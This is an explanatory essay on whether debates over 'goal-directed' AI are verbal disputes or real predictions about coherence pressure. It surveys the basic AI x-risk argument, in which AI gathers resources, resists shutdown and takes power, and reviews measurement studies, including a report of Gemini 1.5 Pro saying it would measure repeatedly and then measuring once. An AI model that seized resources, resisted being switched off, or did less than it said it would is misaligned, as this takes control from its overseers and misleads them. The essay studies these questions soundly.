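# Disagreement over "goal-directed" AI: a matter of definition, or a prediction about coherence?

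## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

People who study AI risk disagree about whether advanced AI systems will be "goal-directed". In one rough sense, a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes some favoured outcome more likely, but there is no common definition more precise than that. Some writers apply the word to anything that tends to push the world towards a result, while others reserve it for a machine that would take every effective opportunity to achieve its goal. The disagreement matters because a widely discussed argument that AI could destroy humanity starts from the premise that advanced systems will be goal-directed, and it is not obvious which sense of the word the argument requires.

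Suppose Ana says that advanced AI will be goal-directed and Ben says that it won't. Asked to explain what she expects without using that term, Ana describes a system that runs a company's warehouses. It keeps the shelves full, reroutes lorries when a road closes, and copes with most other disruptions. Ben expects systems like that too. He was denying that the system would buy up the road network, or fight off anyone who tried to switch it off, to keep the shelves fuller. If Ana never expected that either, they disagree only about what "goal-directed" means.

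But Ana may think that further training, greater ability and the warehouse system's own reflection on what it is trying to do will make it steadily more single-minded, until it behaves in just the way Ben finds absurd. Ben thinks it will go on running warehouses. In that case, even if they agreed on what "goal-directed" means, they would still disagree about how the system will behave.

Here, a loosely goal-pursuing system is one that tends to bring about an outcome in many circumstances but does not take every effective opportunity to do so. A coherent optimiser ranks outcomes consistently and acts across situations to get the highest-ranked one it can. Ana and Ben both expect loosely goal-pursuing systems, but they may disagree about whether such systems turn into coherent optimisers.

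### The basic argument for AI risk

A clear short statement of the risk argument comes from someone who wrote it out in order to list the holes in it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave it three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, and "superhuman" means somewhat more capable than the most capable human):

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one of them is likely to be goal-directed.
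2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be, from a human point of view, about as bad as a universe with nothing in it.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

The step from goals to bad goals rests partly on the claim that nearly any goal, even one that sounds harmless, gives an agent a reason to want control over resources if the agent pursues it without limit. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are rivals for the energy. She adds that some goals are profitable for a while and ruinous later, such as maximising a company's revenue when that is an AI's sole objective, and that there is no known procedure for giving a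 powerful system a particular goal. The last step is that superhuman systems with bad goals might destroy humanity quickly, or might accumulate power until humans no longer controlled the future.

The whole argument depends on its first step, for which Grace gives three reasons. One is economic value. A customer who can give a system an objective and leave it to achieve that objective doesn't have to work out a plan. A system that isn't goal-directed might do almost the same intellectual work, but a person would have to decide what the objective required and make each request separately. Another reason is that machine learning may produce systems that pursue goals even where the developers did not intend it.

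The remaining reason, coherence arguments, bears most directly on Ana and Ben. These are arguments that an agent with conflicting preferences will lose things it values, and would therefore do better with consistent preferences. Grace's outline uses them to suggest that a system with some goal-directedness will become more strongly goal-directed over time. Economic value and training are meant to explain why goal-pursuing systems would exist at all, while coherence arguments are about how such a system will change once it exists.

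Grace then objects that "goal-directedness" is vague, and that the property customers will pay for may not be the one that makes most goals deadly. Companies may well want loosely goal-pursuing systems. A system at the loosest end of that range, among what Grace calls "weak pseudo-agents", might be very useful without ever searching for a new way to reach its goal. But the claim that most goals are catastrophic is most plausible for coherent optimisers. If the first step of the argument delivers only loosely goal-pursuing systems and the second step needs coherent optimisers, the argument has a gap. A process that turned loosely goal-pursuing systems into coherent optimisers would close it. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

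### Utility functions and money pumps

The idea of a coherent optimiser is related to a mathematical idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it can calculate the expected utility of each available act by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, then adding the results.

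The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent and the walker's utilities are those in this table.

| Act | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

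The walker should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain fell to 20 per cent, the sums would be 7.6 with the umbrella and 8.0 without, so the walker should leave it behind. The two sums are equal at 25 per cent.

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices always maximise the expected value of a single utility function. An agent that weighed outcomes by one set of numbers in the morning and another after lunch would not qualify. The theory puts very little restriction on what the numbers may be, so a walker who loves getting soaked would have a different table but be just as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, which describes expected utility theory as the orthodox account, calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality because it concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, not which desires are appropriate. Grace points out that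 the computation is intractable, so no physical machine could be a perfect expected-utility maximiser.

The standard explanation of why an agent would want its attitudes to fit together uses the example of an agent whose attitudes don't. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a preference cycle. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

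Suppose the agent starts with A and 10 dollars, and will pay 1 dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts. For the same reason, it then trades C and a dollar for B, and B and a dollar for A. After three swaps the agent has A again but only 7 dollars, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version with an apple, a pear and a quince, in which the agent also prefers any fruit to nothing and could spend its money on fruit. Without some assumption of that kind, losing money might not leave the agent worse off by its own preferences.

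Other round trips are sensible. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back also ends up where she started with less money. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines the airline boasting that it has money-pumped its customer, who is not worried because she wanted a short stay in Paris. So nobody can identify a money pump from the trades alone, without knowing what the agent cares about. The swaps of A, B and C count as a pump only because the example stipulates that the agent cares about which item it holds and about its dollars.

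Preference coherence means that an agent's preferences are free of conflicts of this sort. Decision theorists have proved theorems that extend the lesson from cycles to other conflicts, though what exactly the theorems establish is disputed. Even a flawless theorem would not show that any real system becomes more coherent, because an agent with a preference cycle may never meet a trader, may not notice the cycle, or may be unable to change its own preferences. AI Impacts describes a "coherence pressure" that pushes minds towards coherence, other things being equal, and adds that for all anyone knows the pressure is often too weak to matter. The term is useful in a slightly wider sense, for any process, weak or strong, that makes a system's preferences or conduct more coherent over time, whether it works through the system itself or through the people who build it.

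### Verbal disputes, and a test for them

Ana and Ben could have discovered that evening that they had agreed about the machines all along. Philosophers call an argument a verbal dispute when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. David Chalmers opens *Verbal Disputes* with an example from William James. A man walks quickly round a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind it. Anyone who accepts both points has no further fact to discover.

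Few real arguments are so easy to sort out, and people often cannot define the words they use. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't require definitions, which he calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be more than verbal and must be part of the original dispute. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

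Suppose two managers disagree about whether a colleague is hard-working. To find out why, we could ask each of them to describe what she does all day without using that word. They might both say that she is at her desk for ten hours and finishes very little. Then they agree about what she does, but one uses "hard-working" to mean long hours and the other uses it to mean results. Or one might say that she stays ten hours and the other that she slips out after six. Then they disagree about what she does, and the door records could settle it.

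Chalmers has a special version of the test for questions of the form "What is X?", called the "subscript gambit". The parties give each definition its own label and stop using the original word. The managers would distinguish hard-working₁ (putting in long hours) from hard-working₂ (getting a lot done), and ask whether they disagree about anything they can state with these labels. They might agree on every fact about her hours and output and still disagree over whether someone who is hard-working₁ but not hard-working₂ should be promoted. Chalmers treats free will in the same way. One philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, another as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Once they label the two abilities separately, they may find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires the second, which is a serious question, or that they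 no longer disagree about anything.

Some people will protest that we still don't know which of the two is really freedom, or really hard work. Chalmers answers that once the parties agree about everything else, the remaining question is about usage. Usage can matter a great deal. If the managers' company has promised a bonus to "hard-working staff", somebody has to decide what the promise meant, but the managers would learn nothing new about their colleague from that decision.

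Several of Chalmers's qualifications bear on the argument about AI. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, so one pair of people can disagree over a sentence because they use a word differently, while another pair disagrees about the facts. A dispute can also be partly verbal, with the word obscuring a real disagreement. Agreement can be merely verbal too. Two people may both accept that advanced AI will be goal-directed while expecting entirely different machines. Applying the test also takes judgment. In rare cases the banned word is so basic that the language has no other way to state the disagreement, and a search can turn up a real dispute that is close to the original one but isn't what the parties were arguing about.

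Asking what would change each person's mind helps guard against that last mistake. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. The term comes from a technique that Duncan Sabien describes in *Double Crux*, written for the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches methods of reasoning. His example is a person who favours school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften the differences between richer and poorer pupils. If this person learned that dress codes do neither, they might well drop the policy, or discover that they had other reasons for it. When the same claim is a crux for both sides, it is a double crux, and the two people can stop arguing about dress codes and test the claim by observing classrooms.

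Chalmers's idea that one disagreement can be part of another is close to this. On his working definition, a narrower dispute is part of a wider one if reasonable parties who came to agree on the narrower claim, either way, would then agree on the wider one too. He excludes cases where they would agree on the wider claim only because they had settled how to use a word. Testing for a verbal dispute therefore means, in practice, looking for something very like a double crux in plain vocabulary.

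A search for a crux can fail even when the disagreement is real, because people often rest a belief on many considerations, and changing their minds about any one of them would not overturn it. It therefore helps to grade cruxes from weak to strong. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They asked people who disagreed about the danger of AI to look for questions, most of which would be answered by 2030, and judged each question by how much learning the answer would be expected to shift a participant's forecast of catastrophe.

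### Two readings of the dispute

Grace applied a version of the test to "goal-directed" in 2021, in a reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She asked whether the two of them merely meant different things by the word. She thought not, because she saw a "major difference in physical expectations" between their views. On one view, coherence arguments together with some further assumptions imply danger from AI, and on the other they do not. She also labelled the word with Shah's first name wherever she meant his usage, which is effectively the subscript gambit.

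Her answer is a little hasty. A person can reject an argument and accept its conclusion on other grounds, so two people might disagree about what coherence arguments imply and still make the same predictions about future AI. To show that their dispute is about the future of AI, we would need a claim, stated without the disputed word, that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and there is an obvious candidate.

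People who argue over whether advanced AI will be "goal-directed" use the word in various senses. On one view, they have a real disagreement about whether training, growing capability and self-reflection turn systems that loosely pursue goals into coherent optimisers. On the rival view, they expect much the same machines, or would if they described them, and disagree only about which machines to call goal-directed.

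The rival view, that the disagreement is a matter of definition, has some general support. Chalmers thinks that verbal disputes affect the literature on almost every "What is X?" question in philosophy, and "goal-directed" is loose enough to produce them. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal is a severe charge with a heavy burden of proof, since it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. That warning assumes that philosophers state their positions carefully, so it has somewhat less force for a debate conducted largely in blog posts and their comments.

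Neither reading has to be true of everyone. The first can hold even when both parties accept that coherence pressure exists. Grace observes that any such force has a finite strength, and that how fast it would change a given system is an empirical question. Ana and Ben might agree that the warehouse system is under some pressure to become more coherent. But if Ana expects that pressure to transform the system within a few years, and Ben expects no visible change during its working life, they still disagree about the system itself.

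## What "goal-directed" means to different authors, and what each meaning predicts

To apply Chalmers's subscript gambit to "goal-directed", we first need to know which of at least five meanings people have in mind. These range from one weak enough that a robot lying on the floor and twitching satisfies it to one so strong that no physically possible machine fully does.

### From any behaviour at all to a utility maximiser

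In the weakest meaning, which comes from decision theory, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, even one that an observer could only write down afterwards. "Rationalisable" is a better word for this. The twitching robot is rationalisable because a utility function can give 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else, and a similar function exists for any other behaviour. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complains in *AGI safety from first principles* that the framework therefore doesn't narrow down what anyone should expect of powerful AI. People usually adopt this meaning by accident, because "it maximises a utility function" sounds like a description of something formidable.

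Rohin Shah's usage is much closer to ordinary speech. In her reply, Grace took him to mean roughly whatever intuitively seems goal-directed, such as behaving similarly across situations and accumulating resources. The twitching robot doesn't count, and neither does a machine that picks whichever option is labeled "A". This describes the term by example, so it leaves some cases open. For instance, a monk who has prayed at the same hours for forty years behaves very consistently but accumulates nothing, and it isn't obvious whether he qualifies.

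Grace treats goal-directedness as something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at the bottom, followed by a thermostat with a better rule for adjusting the heat, and then one that also controls the windows intelligently. Much further up, there might be a system that seeks out every good-value opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. The perfect expected-utility maximiser is at the top. No physical machine can get that far, so Grace calls every real system that pushes towards a goal, including a person, a pseudo-agent. She suspects that humans may not be very far up the spectrum, but thinks they are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

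In her terms, a weak pseudo-agent greatly raises the chance of some outcome but acts even less like a maximiser than a person does. Her example is a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If its hands are by its legs and its body is in the kitchen, it raises its hands to its waist. The robot has an instruction like these for every position it can be in, and a designer has arranged the instructions so that following them usually leaves the house tidy.

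No part of this robot works out what would make the house tidier, so there is no reason to expect it to discover a new way of tidying or to cope in a house with a different layout. Grace sees "zero pressure" on it to become more coherent, unless some of its reflexes happen to steer its thinking towards changing itself. Its owners might replace it with something cleverer, but that would be because of pressure on them, not on the robot.

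### Goals inside the system

An outside observer could learn nearly everything about whether a system's behaviour is rationalisable, and a good deal about whether the system is goal-directed in Shah's sense. But Ngo is interested in how a system arrives at its behaviour. He distinguishes the objectives a system was designed or selected for from the goals the system itself has. For example, evolution gave insects the instincts to maintain complex societies, though no insect is trying to maintain a society. Similarly, Ngo thinks AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two AI systems that play video games, are probably good at winning without understanding what winning is.

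He considers a definition from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. Ngo finds this promising but isn't sure what "explicitly represents" means, since it's hard to say what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He proposes six traits instead:

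- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan that it judges best;
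- flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of them. A satnav has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers round traffic jams. People have much of each, but they also follow some rules regardless of the consequences and are sometimes in conflict with themselves. Coherence in Ngo's sense is broader than preference coherence. Someone who takes up a new ambition every month lacks it to some extent, even if their preferences contain no cycle on any given day.

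### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict some things by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires, and that we are justified in doing so where it works. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer records what a system does and compares two explanations. One treats the system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent, which tries to achieve something. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

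probability of an agent = P(behaviour if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

Each term on the right is an average over many particular goals or many particular rules, and the general version of the method gives simpler descriptions more weight. The method classifies a falling stone as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

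The calculation can favour describing a system as an agent even when the system doesn't plan. One component of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can pick strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The calculation therefore strongly favours describing this component in terms of goals, though it might do badly on Ngo's list.

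Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. The agent explanations assumed the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were roughly 940 times as probable under the agent explanation. The method also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach. It classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and gave one that moved at random a 0.08 probability of being an agent.

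In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. When the hypotheses included agents that sometimes switch goals, the calculation showed that the triangle was almost certainly an agent. Without that hypothesis, a device was the better explanation. So a system can count as an agent here without sticking to a single goal, and whether it does depends on which explanations the observer considers.

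MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that compares a goal with blind guessing. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end or the other, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone guessing blindly gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who supposes that the mouse wants cheese, but is imperfect at getting it, can give the cheese direction a probability of 0.8. The score is the difference in predictive accuracy, which means the average logarithm of the probability that each observer gave to what the mouse actually did:

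(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, since it is just as predictable. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness because, at each level of success, the observer assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve it.

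If nobody knows what a system's goal is, researchers can look for the goal that best predicts its behaviour, but they have to restrict the search. If it includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the top score, which is rationalisability again. So MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to score a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on the text it outputs. They instead measure goals about outcomes, such as reaching a certain square of a grid. But a system can then score low because it is pursuing a goal nobody thought to measure.

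The mouse's score also mixes up ability and effort. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might do its best and still look half-hearted. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses on the goal in its instructions. Their score is:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

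Suppose the task is to pick the two blocks that make the tallest tower. Random picks average 15 centimetres, the model averages 16.5, and it would average 17 if it measured the blocks as well as it can. Its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring but uses all the ability it has would score 1.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks with simulated blocks. They estimated each model's ability by testing it on parts of the task separately. Every measurement was noisy, so a careful builder would repeat it. But all the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement of each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

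The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something about the model as well as the task. These models are now well out of date, though, and a model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have rewarded short answers and quick completion, which would compete with careful measuring. Shah is a co-author of this paper, but its definition is about using the available resources and doesn't mention accumulating more, so it differs from the sense of "goal-directed" that Grace named after him.

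*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language-model agent, which is a language model that can take actions as well as write. The researchers checked what the agent could do, altered its environment, and gave it tasks with several goals. They also used probes, which read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information relevant to the goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were only a means to something else. But its behaviour was sensitive to difficulty and to irrelevant features that looked like goals. A coherent optimiser that understood its task would have no reason to respond to those features.

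### The same cases under each meaning

The meanings are easier to compare when applied to the same examples. Suppose the language-model agent in the table spends several hours finding and repairing a fault in a large program, and tries another approach when the first one fails.

| Case | Rationalisable | Shah's sense, as Grace describes it | Grace's spectrum | Ngo's internal sense | Measured senses |
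|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Hardly: it is consistent but gathers nothing | The bottom | No | Borderline |
| Robot that only twitches | Yes | No | Not on it, if the twitches favour no outcome | No, unless a plan lies behind the twitches | Very low, if the twitches are random |
| House-tidier made of reflexes | Yes | Partly, in its own house | Weak pseudo-agent | No | Probably high in its own house |
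| Human | Yes | Yes | Some way up | Yes, with lapses | High for some goals |
| Language-model agent on a task of several hours | Yes | Largely, during the task | Above the house-tidier, but how far is unclear | It plans and adapts; whether it has goals of its own is unsettled | Mixed, in tests on simpler tasks |

The answer in the first column is the same in all five rows, so calling a system rationalisable gives us no information about it. The answers in the other columns differ most for the house-tidier. Nobody has scored this imaginary robot, but the treatment of AlphaGo suggests how it would be judged. The robot's thousands of rules would take a long time to state, while "it tidies the house" takes four words, so an observer who saw it only at home might well decide that it was an agent. Ngo, however, would look at the rules and find no planning.

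Moving the robot to a different house would bring the two verdicts closer together, because it would make the motions of picking things up where there was nothing to pick up. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score reflects the situations a system actually meets, and that a goal that predicts its behaviour there may not predict it elsewhere.

The language-model agent is harder to place. Ngo could imagine language models that had none of his six traits but answered questions beyond any human's knowledge. A system that repairs a program over several hours needs two of them, planning and flexibility. But the example doesn't show whether the system has the trait Ngo calls scale, which would require its choices to be sensitive to something beyond the repair.

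### Where a prediction comes in

None of these five meanings implies anything about how AI systems will change. Someone who says "advanced AI will be goal-directed", or adds "so it will be dangerous", is making a prediction, and what they are predicting depends on which meaning they have in mind.

If "goal-directed" means rationalisable, then "advanced AI will be goal-directed" is certainly true, without any forecast. But it doesn't follow that advanced AI will be dangerous, because thermostats and the robot twitching on the floor are equally goal-directed in this sense.

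If they instead meant a weak pseudo-agent, their claim is a modest forecast that advanced systems will tend to bring about particular outcomes, and Ben would accept it. Grace describes a possible world in which some of these systems trade shares, some direct traffic, and one tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system plans and thinks about its competitors, as a person with that goal would, but it doesn't invent a technology for manipulating everybody's brains. The basic argument still needs something to push such systems up the spectrum. Grace points out that how far up they would have to go before they could cause a disaster is an empirical question.

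Some other dangers don't depend on coherence pressure. Ngo mentions that AI systems might gain power without aiming for it, perhaps because people give it to them, and gives the example of a system that plays the stock market very well without understanding the effect on society. Someone who worries mainly about dangers like this can be alarmed about AI without being concerned about coherence pressure.

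A high score on one of the measures doesn't establish danger either. A model that got full marks on Everitt and colleagues' test would be building towers as well as it could. They do see a connection with risk, because they think a system has to be very goal-directed, in their sense, before it will use unethical means to reach a long-term goal. They say many ethical principles depend on pursuing goals only partially. For example, it's good to make money, but not by fraud. But a tower-building test doesn't show whether a model would commit fraud when that was the best way to reach its goal, unless researchers give it the opportunity.

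In Shah's sense, accumulating resources is part of what "goal-directed" means. Anyone who predicts that advanced AI will be goal-directed has therefore already predicted much of what people fear, so this first claim needs most of the supporting argument. Perhaps some pressure will turn loosely goal-pursuing systems into ones that accumulate resources, or somebody will build such a system deliberately.

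The same two possibilities arise for Ngo's internal sense. He argues that his six traits are abilities that have to develop during training and won't appear unless something selects for them. He also expects economic competition to push researchers towards training methods that produce them. A company could also succeed in deliberately building a far-sighted planner, whether or not loosely goal-pursuing systems ever change. But Ngo observes that a highly agentic AI might never try to gain influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to humans. A coherent optimiser near the top of Grace's spectrum also needs either a pressure or a deliberate builder, and neither could produce a perfect maximiser.

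Each meaning of "goal-directed" needs its own separate prediction before it gives us cause for alarm, and rationalisability gives us no cause for alarm at all. This also complicates the idea that the real disagreement is about coherence pressure. Ana and Ben could agree that the warehouse system will never become more single-minded by itself, and that nobody will gradually make it so, but disagree about whether a rival company will build and launch a ruthless optimiser from scratch. They would then have a real disagreement about the future, but it would be about what companies will choose to build.

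### One property or several

A forecast that systems will become "more goal-directed" also assumes that goal-directedness is a single property. Grace is not sure that her spectrum is a single line. She suggests that how consistently a system evaluates its options may be quite separate from how inclined it is to modify itself to become more coherent, and that calling both "more agentic" obscures the difference. A chess program can rate every position by the same formula without ever trying to improve the formula, while some people read many self-help books without becoming any more consistent.

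If the warehouse system became more consistent in how it weighed full shelves against fuel costs, it would be a better warehouse manager, and Ben would have no reason to be surprised. He would have reason to be surprised if it began rewriting itself to care only about shelves. On a single scale of goal-directedness, both changes would move the system in the same direction.

Some critics go further and deny that agency is a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a division in the world, as "gold" does, and not just one that suits our purposes, as "weed" does. In people, the abilities that we call agency usually come together. Someone who can plan a career can normally also notice when the plan has failed, and wants to stay alive to carry it out. An AI system might have only some of these abilities, and if we called it an agent, we would be inclined to assume it had the rest. We might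 also come to think of utility maximisation as the mature form of agency, and so assume that any system that falls short of it is developing towards it. Ngo's six separate scales are a partial remedy, because they make it easy to describe a system that plans very well but has only short-term goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score shows only how well a system fits the framework the observer chose. Some of their examples are technical. In a maze with no cheese, for instance, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They accept that better definitions could deal with cases like this. Their more serious objection is about how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop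 being hungry, and watching it run doesn't show which.

They are also doubtful about looking for goals inside a system, since two systems might pursue the same goal by completely different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes in general, because the networks were very simple and the classifier was given only their weights. The probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead read a network's activity while it works on a task.

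Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no objective score, Ana and Ben still have something to disagree about. An observer who has only seen the warehouse system reroute lorries may find that "keep the shelves full" and "keep the shelves full by the usual methods of a warehouse manager" fit its behaviour equally well. But if the system ever has the chance to buy the road network, the first description predicts that it will, and the second that it won't.

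## Shah's argument that coherence implies no particular behaviour, and Grace's reply

Suppose Ana tried to defend her prediction about the road network using nothing but decision theory. She might reason like this:

1. People will build superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so its preferences will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
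3. We can therefore treat it as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. So it will gather resources and protect itself, since those help with almost any goal, and it will kill us all.

Rohin Shah recalled in the comments under Grace's 2021 essay that he used to hear arguments like this fairly often. It would be remarkable if one of them worked, because none of the steps mentions what the system was built to do or whether it wants anything. Some critics reject step 2. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies, those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Shah objected in 2018 that the argument fails even if we grant step 2, because step 3 is true of everything.

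### A utility function for any behaviour

The twitching robot is Shah's example, and he gives its utility function in a form that fits any agent. Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened in the world so far, and let a be something the agent could do next. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot can twitch its left arm or its right arm, and a fixed rule inside it determines which arm it twitches after each history. Over ten twitches it collects 10 units of utility. If it broke the rule once, it would collect at most 9. No other behaviour would collect more than 10, so the robot maximises U. Uncertainty about the future makes no difference, because the twitch the rule selects is worth 1 whatever happens afterwards.

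In the same way, the agent that lost 3 dollars by swapping A for C, C for B and B for A perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each of those swaps. Grace mentions two other ways the robot could count as coherent. It might have preferences about the whole history of the universe and want the one that is actually occurring, including its own twitches. Or it might be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case twitching is as good as any other behaviour.

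Grace restates Shah's argument in steps, which in slightly different words are these:

1. Any behaviour that we could observe is consistent with maximising expected utility.
2. So the fact that a system maximises expected utility implies nothing about what we will see it do.
3. In particular, it doesn't imply that the system will behave in a goal-directed way, unless "goal-directed" applies to all behaviour.
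4. Some behaviour poses no dire risk to humanity. So a notion of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour cannot imply that AI is dangerous.

Because of the last step, Grace thinks that she and Shah expected different things of the world and weren't just arguing about a word. Ana can call the twitching robot goal-directed, but the robot isn't dangerous, so she can't then infer that something is dangerous just because the word applies to it.

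### What counts as an outcome

Shah's construction works because U ranks whole histories. An obvious repair is to require an agent's utility function to rank something simpler. Richard Ngo considered this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He was responding to Shah and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had argued that sufficiently strong optimisation would remove any incoherence a human could easily spot. On Yudkowsky's view, we should therefore not expect to predict any particular lapse in a powerful agent's coherence.

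Ngo points out that the usual axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, between mostly hypothetical alternatives. Yudkowsky's claim is about what we would observe an agent doing over time. To connect the axioms to that claim, we have to decide what the agent's preferences are about, and Ngo tries two possibilities.

His example is an agent that pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another 50 to go on to Berkeley, and another 50 to return to San Francisco. If its preferences are about "world-trajectories", meaning ways the universe could play out from beginning to end, it may want the round trip, like the visitor to Paris. If its preferences are about "world-states", meaning snapshots of the universe at an instant, it seems to have paid 150 dollars to end up where it started.

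Yudkowsky treats circular journeys like this as incoherent, so he presumably has something like snapshots in mind. But Ngo knows of no theorem that requires an agent to care about snapshots, and some sensible goals are not about them. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot might not show whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest. Many people also want to keep their promises, which depends on what they said in the past.

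Even if we judge the traveller's preferences only over snapshots of the world, we can't quite show that they are incoherent. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, so the final state differs from the first. We normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think they are being inconsistent, although only the later choice leads to a world in which they have an ice cream and remember turning one down. But no axiom stops an agent from caring a great deal about that memory.

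Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and use Shah's looser notion of goal-directedness instead. That notion is openly subjective and does not exclude goals that people actually have. Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the essay's general argument.

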